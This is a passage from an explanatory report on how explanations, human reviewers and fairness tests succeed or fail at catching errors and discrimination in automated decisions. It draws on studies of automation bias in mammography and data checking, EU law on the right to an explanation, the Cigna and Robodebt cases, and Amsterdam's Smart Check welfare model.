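| Correct predictions followed (of 70) | 63 | 65 |
| Wrong predictions followed (of 30) | 15 | 17 |
| Total followed | 78 | 82 |
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 78 |

The person makes two fewer mistakes of their own but catches only 13 of the system's 30 errors, down from 15. A firm that measures only overall accuracy would not notice this weaker safeguard, because the total number of mistakes is the same. The system's errors may also repeatedly affect the same kinds of people, whereas the reviewers' own mistakes may be more scattered.

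The participants in this study were not professionals, and newer models than GPT-4o existed by the time the study ended. But an earlier experiment had similar results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Adding links to sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

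### When explanations do help

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for these weak results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it.

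In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the suggested path highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, because following a line and looking for a broken wall was much easier than solving the maze.

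Highlighting the path led to less over-reliance than writing it out as "left, up, right", which took more effort to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

An explanation of a loan decision rarely makes an error obvious. An attribution chart can prompt a loan officer to check whether the late payments on file belong to the applicant, which is easy and useful. But the chart can't show whether the applicant will repay, so explanations are better at exposing wrong inputs than wrong predictions.

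Choosing when to show explanations may also help. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that doctors accepted 26 per cent of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, but only 8 per cent when it was lower. Showing reasons against the AI's advice when trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent among doctors and laypeople. The method depended on users reporting their trust after every decision, once they had learned the right answer. Banks lack such prompt feedback on loans, because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learn whether a rejected applicant would have.

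Engineers can do more with explanations than loan officers can, because they can look for patterns across many cases and then change the model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students trained in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

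In another test, a text classifier scored 94 per cent on held-out data but only 57 per cent on websites from outside that collection. LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words from message headers, such as "Posting". People without machine-learning expertise marked words for removal over three rounds, and after about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifier did much better on the new websites. Explanations can thus reveal a fault that a test misses because the test data contain the same flaw. This works only if people can recognise the fault. Snow is plainly irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, but a postcode that stands in for ethnicity may look like an ordinary input.

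### What the law lets a person demand

People affected by a decision need an explanation so that they can contest it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice settled much of what this means.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency explained to her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, there were clear signs that this information did not match the profiling behind the refusal.

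The Court ruled that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, and the complexity of its system does not excuse it from the duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

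The ruling makes an unfaithful explanation a legal problem as well as a technical one. But its reach is limited, because the GDPR provision mainly covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), notes that under the earlier SCHUFA judgment, a credit score itself counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Where staff genuinely weigh a score among other evidence, the person scored may have a weaker claim to an explanation under this provision.

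The right also helps only people who use it. If one in five wrongly refused applicants asked for an explanation, half of those identified the error, and half of those got the decision reversed, the right would correct 5 per cent of wrongful refusals. Delay can reduce its value further. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to explain its assessment adequately. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision declined to do so, and the customer sued again. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after her first victory, and left the Vienna court to apply the ruling to her case.

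## What human oversight catches and what it misses

A customer who contests an automated refusal may wait years for a result. Human oversight should work sooner, because a person inside the organisation checks the system's output and corrects errors before they hurt anyone. In experiments, reviewers catch most obvious errors but miss many others, and they sometimes replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

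### From an error to a correction

To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, have the authority to change it, and act in time. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects a nurse with a foreign diploma, for example, the reviewer must pick her out of several hundred rejections, find out that the diploma is valid, have the authority to reinstate her, and do so before someone else gets the job.

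Failure at any step defeats the safeguard, so the chances multiply. Suppose a reviewer notices 70 per cent of wrong rejections, judges 80 per cent of those correctly, may overrule the tool in 80 per cent of the remaining cases, and acts in time in 90 per cent of those:

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.40

Sixty per cent of the errors get through even though no single step looks weak. If a manager forbids overrides, a reviewer with perfect judgement still cannot correct any errors.

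*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for effective oversight, describes what it takes to notice an error, interpret it and act on it. Reviewers can notice an error only if the relevant information is available and visible on the screen. How they interpret it depends on their experience, their prior beliefs and the downsides they expect from intervening. To act, they need permission, skill and willingness, and an intervention must still be feasible.

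A human reviewer can make the correct decision too late to prevent harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If a police system picks out the wrong person for arrest and search, an officer can correct the error by releasing them later, but the harm has already happened.

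### Why catching more errors means overturning more correct outputs

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people try to pick out a signal from background noise. In oversight, the reviewer finds each output suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some look normal, and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer sets a threshold of suspicion and overturns every output above it. With a lower threshold, the reviewer catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs.

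Suppose the reviewer's suspicion of an output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct outputs and on 2 for wrong ones. If the reviewer overturns an output whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold t, they catch a share 1 − Φ(t − 2) of the wrong outputs and overturn a share 1 − Φ(t) of the correct ones, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table applies these formulas to 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

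| Reviewer's threshold | Wrong outputs caught (of 100) | Correct outputs overturned (of 9,900) | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 (cautious) | 16 | 13 | 97 |
| 2 (moderate) | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 1 (eager) | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 |

The moderate reviewer catches half of the errors but leaves almost three times as many wrong results as having no reviewer. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so overturning even a small share of the correct ones produces many new mistakes. If the only aim were to minimise mistakes, the best threshold would be about 3.3, and review would reduce the total from 100 to 95.

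Mistakes are rarely equally harmful, though. An unnecessary second scan does far less harm than a missed tumour. If missing an error is about 100 times as bad as overturning a correct output, the eager threshold is best. A firm that tells reviewers to "use their judgement" leaves each of them to guess how much worse one mistake is than the other.

Reviewers can catch more errors without overturning more correct outputs only if they get better at telling the two apart. If wrong outputs were centred on 3 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would catch 84 errors and overturn 225 correct outputs instead of 1,571. Better information, more time and relevant training can improve reviewers' judgment in this way. Telling them to be more vigilant may only lower their threshold.

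### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

In this model, automation bias may lead a reviewer who trusts the system to demand stronger evidence before overruling it, or to look less carefully and so find less evidence.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They graded each one on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast scans, after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

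| Radiologists | Mammograms graded correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, a high rate. The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the study does not show how well they would have done alone.

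AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer pilot study, in which a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammography cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also examined these images slightly less.

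The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 21 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. In both groups of cases, they flagged fewer as suspicious with AI, which is what a higher threshold for suspicion would produce. A hospital that counts only false alarms would see an improvement. The sample was small, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening remains uncertain.

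An AI's false alarms can sway inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

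One objection to such experiments is that participants have little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in most of the studies it reviewed, but many of those used online workers with no stake in the task. Four studies found no such bias, and all four gave experts tasks that matched their own work. The mammography results weaken this objection, since radiologists were doing something close to their normal job. But they could have been less careful than usual because no patient's treatment depended on their answers, or more careful because they had no waiting list to get through.

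### Which errors people catch

A much larger experiment shows how much the result depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check carbon emission figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors.

| Planted error | Share of participants who corrected it |
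|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

Participants did well when they could compare the figure with the table in front of them, but badly when they had to understand and apply a rule, even though the rules appeared on every screen. In another case, recognising that the figure was correct took specialist knowledge, and only 21 per cent got it right. Loan officers similarly find it easier to catch wrong inputs than wrong predictions.

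Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of effort. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and the other half only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to do the extra work made fewer corrections and accepted more errors, a result that Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites in its discussion of automation bias. Yet their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, the two groups' accuracy did not differ. The extra effort seems to have made people less willing to reject figures without changing how well they could tell right from wrong, which is still a problem for a firm whose main concern is missed errors.

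The bonus offered to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already doing their best. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect did not matter either. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who viewed it favourably missed more errors than sceptics did, though fewer than half of all participants had answered the attitude survey.

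### Whether overseers stop discrimination

Discrimination is harder to oversee than emission figures, which have a right answer, because a choice between two applicants can look reasonable and still be part of a biased pattern. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested such oversight in an experiment with professionals (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

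The study had three stages. In the first, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to simulate work. To simulate repaying a loan, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced their accuracy from about 91 or 92 per cent to 84.5 per cent.

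In the last stage, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals from the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Those with AI support saw a grade for each applicant and an explanation of how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Part of the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

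| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender | Favoured women | Bias against men disappeared | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | No reduction in bias | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the fair and generic systems equally often, but did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

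Gaudeul and colleagues see the professionals' disregard for much of the AI's advice as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. But this disregard did not stop the discrimination. The generic system turned a preference for women into a preference for men, even though its users knew that it took gender into account. A slight push in one direction can change the overall result across thousands of choices. The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, as much with either AI as without one.

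The experiment involved a few euros and an artificial task, so we can't use it to estimate how much discrimination to expect in real hiring. It does show that giving professionals the power to overrule a biased system, and warning them about the bias, may not be enough to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

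### Time, targets and fear of blame

Participants in experiments usually have time to think and no manager to please, but reviewers at work may have neither advantage. The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to compare claims for payment with preset criteria, and company doctors sign off the denials. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) drew on internal documents and former executives to report that doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. Plaintiffs suing Cigna allege extremely short reviews, with doctors denying over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total.

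No court has confirmed this figure. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats it only as an allegation. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and decides whether they would support a case. The judge found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge let the suit proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, with permission to amend them. In a statement carried by Healthcare Finance News, Cigna said that the review helps to pay doctors faster and takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. When the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, they were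 still gathering evidence and had not yet argued whether the case should become a class action.

Another Cigna case shows what a careful check can catch. For *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) interviewed Debby Day, a former medical director who said the company cared more about speed than accuracy and threatened to fire her for being slow. She once noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and correcting the mistake avoided an almost certain denial. Day was checking people's work rather than a machine's, but people reviewing AI outputs need time for the same kind of check.

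Performance targets can also change what reviewers try to achieve. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and demanded repayment when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed the demands without proper review.

Fear of blame discourages overrides. Reviewers can blame the system if they accept a wrong output, but not if they overturn a correct one. In Poland, a public employment system sorted job seekers into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

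Checking an AI's work can also be dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need to oversee AI. Gaube and colleagues describe how people who rely on AI get less practice and less feedback, which erodes their expertise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge saw a similar problem in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, which the EDPS quotes. She observed that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. In the radiology studies, experience was the best protection against wrong suggestions, and radiologists who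 train with AI from the start may gain less of it.

### Responsibility without control

When oversight fails, the reviewer may take the blame for something they could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs blame to the benefit of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the driver. Several accidents with human supervisors fit this pattern.

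Blaming a human reviewer for missing a system's error is unfair and can add to the remaining risk. If a bank blames a loan officer for missing a model's wrong refusal, it may replace the officer and leave the model unchanged, so the next officer faces the same errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends asking why the procedures failed and whether the reviewer had more alerts than anyone could handle.

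### Article 14 in practice

Article 14 of the AI Act requires only awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this formulation weak and suggest that it may reflect the state of the science, because researchers have not yet settled what causes the bias or how to reduce it. The Joint Research Centre's result is a reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since a clear warning did not stop the generic system from influencing people.

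Some systems may avoid the requirement because the Act exempts them from the high-risk category if they examine a completed human assessment and are not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system intended only as support can still sway people, and that it is unclear how anyone could prove a decision was free of its influence.

Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A bank could give its loan officers a clear display, an override button and a course on automation bias, and they might still miss most wrong refusals. Gaube and colleagues note that compliance with oversight rules is hard to test because the criteria are difficult to turn into measurements.

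The share of outputs that reviewers accept is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would also agree with it that often. An auditor needs to know whether the officers disagreed in the right cases. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to treat the system as if it made the decisions by itself.

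### When oversight works

The same experiments also support the case for oversight. Most participants corrected errors they could check against a table, very experienced readers resisted false reports of aneurysms, and Day caught a mistake that would have caused a baby to miss an examination. In each case the reviewer had useful evidence and the knowledge to interpret it.

Faas and colleagues summarise four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own behaviour (which a tired person may lack), and the intention to do the job properly. Poland's advisers often lacked the power, and the targets set under Robodebt undermined the intention. All four are necessary, so training alone would not have fixed either system.

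The EDPS recommended practical measures in September 2025. Several of them change how the reviewer works, not just how much the reviewer knows.

| Measure | How it helps | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides before seeing the system's output | The output cannot influence the first judgement | It takes longer and does not suit urgent decisions |
| Two people review the same case separately | One may catch what the other misses | They may share a blind spot, and the cost roughly doubles |
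| Training includes examples of the system's failures | Reviewers learn what errors look like | New kinds of error may look different |
| Reviewers check a sample of outputs | They have more time for each case | Harm may come first, and nobody checks the other cases |
| External auditors examine workload, culture and reliance on the system | They can find pressures that managers overlook | They see problems only after the system is in use |

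Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much a second reviewer could add. In the earlier example, a moderate reviewer catches 50 of the 100 errors and overturns 225 correct outputs. If two such reviewers make independent mistakes and either can overturn an output, together they catch 75 errors and overturn about 445 correct outputs. A single reviewer who lowered their threshold enough to catch 75 errors would overturn about 900. If both reviewers have to agree, they catch only 25 errors but overturn about five correct outputs. The second reviewer therefore adds information, but the firm still has to choose between missing more errors and overturning more correct outputs. The benefit would be smaller if some errors looked plausible to both reviewers.

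Some problems can't be caught by an overseer who reviews one output at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers or other specialists look for patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. A recruiter who sees one man chosen over one woman can't tell whether the system discriminates, but an analyst with 10,000 decisions may be able to. Gaube and colleagues also include a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

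Feedback would help at both levels. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, a recruiter who learns that they overrule the system mostly in favour of candidates of their own nationality knows what to correct.

### Testing reviewers before relying on them

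Firms test AI systems before release, and can also test the people who oversee them. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that would require organisations to justify using an automated system and disclose how well their human oversight performed in tests. It also calls for standard measures of that performance.

Airports test their security screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert when real threats are rare and records how many of the fictional ones they miss. A bank could similarly add fictional loan applications containing planted errors to its officers' work. It would also need fictional applications with correct outputs, to measure how often officers overturn those.

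The planted errors must resemble the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers but only 31 per cent of errors that broke a definition, so a test made up only of misspelt numbers would have overstated how many errors they catch. The test also needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If an officer catches 30 of 40, the estimated detection rate is 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 86 per cent. Waiting for natural errors would take much longer. If one output in 100 is wrong, an officer has to review about 4,000 cases to encounter 40 errors, and the bank may never find out about errors that everybody missed.

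A firm can use the measured catch rate, rather than an assumed one, to estimate residual risk. If the rate is low, more time, better information or a second reviewer may raise it. But the EDPS warns against using oversight to justify a defective system, and argues that organisations should reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, instead of expecting reviewers to correct them.

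## Why discrimination survives fairness testing

Reviewers often fail to correct a system's biased advice, so providers also need to find bias in the system itself, usually by comparing its results for different groups, such as men and women. A system can pass such a test and still discriminate, because the test data may contain the same bias as the system and because fairness has several conflicting mathematical definitions.

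### How a model discriminates without a protected characteristic

Even if a provider removes ethnicity, sex and other legally protected characteristics from the model's inputs, another input can act as a proxy, meaning that it carries much of the same information.

Suppose 1,000 people from an ethnic minority and 1,000 from the majority apply to a bank for a loan. Of the minority applicants, 800 live in the north of the city and 200 in the south. Of the majority applicants, 200 live in the north and 800 in the south. The bank's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, and refuses 30 per cent of northern applicants and 10 per cent of southern ones. It therefore refuses 260 minority applicants and 140 majority applicants, although it treats both groups identically within each district. If northerners repay as reliably as southerners, the north has 200 refusals too many, and 160 of them fall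 on the minority.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups when AI helps with employment decisions, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Banning one proxy leaves others, such as the school an applicant attended.

Bias can also come from the labels, the answers that a model learns to predict. Engineers often take these from past human decisions. Suppose 10 per cent of welfare applications in each of two groups contain a serious error. Caseworkers flag all of these, but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the correct applications in group A and 20 per cent in group B. They therefore flag 19 per cent of all applications in group A and 28 per cent in group B, and a model trained on their records learns to rate group B as riskier.

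Testing this model against the same records would not reveal the problem, because a model that copied the caseworkers perfectly would show no false positives in either group. The same is true of testing a hiring tool against recruiters' past decisions.

Unrepresentative samples are a third cause. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues that hiring tools can shut out qualified people because they rely on data that do not sufficiently reflect all workers. If 2 per cent of the CVs in the data come from people with foreign diplomas, a model can misjudge all of them and still be right in 98 per cent of cases.

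Correcting the data can improve fairness test results without removing the bias. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be treated equally on the usual measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10 per cent when they used data from audit studies, which typically compare how employers treat similar applicants from different groups.

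### What "fair" can mean

A hypothetical system flags people for investigation in two groups of 1,000. The base rate, meaning the share of people who warrant an investigation, is 20 per cent in group A (200 people) and 10 per cent in group B (100 people). In both groups, the system flags 60 per cent of the people who warrant an investigation, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 120 people correctly and 80 wrongly in group A, and 60 correctly and 40 wrongly in group B.

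| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the system flags | 200/1,000 = 20% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flags that are correct | 120/200 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of people who warrant investigation that the system flags | 120/200 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of people who do not warrant investigation that the system flags | 80/800 = 10% | 40/900 = 4.4% |
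| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 80/1,000 = 8% | 40/1,000 = 4% |

A provider could call this system fair because its flags are equally reliable in both groups, but a blameless person in group A could object that they are more than twice as likely to be needlessly investigated as a blameless person in the other group.

The false positive rate follows from three other quantities, in an identity that *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) credits to Chouldechova:

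FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate, so p/(1−p) is the number of people who warrant investigation for each person who doesn't. TPR is the share of them that the system finds. (1−PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. Filling in the numbers gives:

Group A: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10, or 10 per cent

Group B: 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.044, or 4.4 per cent

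The two lines differ only in their base rate, and that alone makes the false positive rates unequal. The provider could equalise them by wrongly flagging 90 people in group B instead of 40. But then only 60 of that group's 150 flags (40 per cent) would be correct, and 50 more innocent people would face an investigation.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that another combination, equal flagging rates and equal PPV, requires true positive rates in inverse proportion to the base rates. In this example, the system would have to find twice the share of relevant people in group B as in group A, such as 80 per cent against 40 per cent.

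### What the impossibility results rule out

Researchers began studying these conflicts during a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found unequal false positive rates, while other researchers found that the tool satisfied predictive parity (equal PPV), which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

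*Maximal Fairness* (2023) summarises the two best-known results. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a system that makes yes-or-no predictions cannot have equal false positive rates, equal PPV and equal false negative rates (1−TPR) across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues studied systems that give each person a risk score, and considered three conditions:

- A given score corresponds to the same actual probability in every group.
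- People who have the predicted outcome receive the same average score in every group.
- People who do not have it also receive the same average score in every group.

All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. For yes-or-no predictions, the identity also allows an exception when a system never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is then zero in every group, even if it misses some people.

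The results rule out exact equality on all the measures, but a poor model can still improve on several at once. Suppose a system has a TPR of 60 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B, and a PPV of 60 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. Its false positive rates are then 10 and 8.3 per cent. A better model with a TPR and PPV of 90 per cent in both groups would have false positive rates of 2.5 and 1.1 per cent. The gaps in all three measures would shrink, and fewer people in either group would face a needless investigation. But the ratio between the false positive rates would grow from 1.2 to 2.25, so whether the better model also counts as fairer can depend on whether the test uses differences or ratios.

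*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports experiments on five real-world datasets in which many models satisfied all three of Chouldechova's conditions within a small margin of error, even when base rates differed moderately. A provider therefore can't use the theorem to excuse a large gap without first looking for a better model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers normally make that choice, and investigators can then request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding real problems. It also wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

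According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing its welfare AI system, Smart Check, in 2019. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

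The city also took many of the precautions that governance frameworks recommend. It consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, and both approved. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of Smart Check, lists staff training, a human check of every flag, and assessments of the system's effects on privacy and human rights. But the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, objected in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

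The training data had two of the weaknesses described above. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, whose labels came from human judgements that the city admitted were subjective. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

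The city tested fairness using the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure is also practical because it requires checking only the people whom the model flags. But it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the size of the whole group, including people who do warrant investigation. If such people are common in a group, the share can look low even when the model flags many of the group's blameless members.

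Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, calculated four measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged (statistical parity) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate, or 1−PPV) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
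| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one by the city's chosen measure, and 70 per cent more likely by the false positive rate. Dutch applicants did worse by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of their flags were wrong. The figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. Because the model was imperfect and these base rates were so far apart, some of the measures had to conflict. But human judgement produced the base rates, so part of the difference between them may be bias.

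The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city corrected only the nationality bias, by reweighting the training data. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among the remaining cases.

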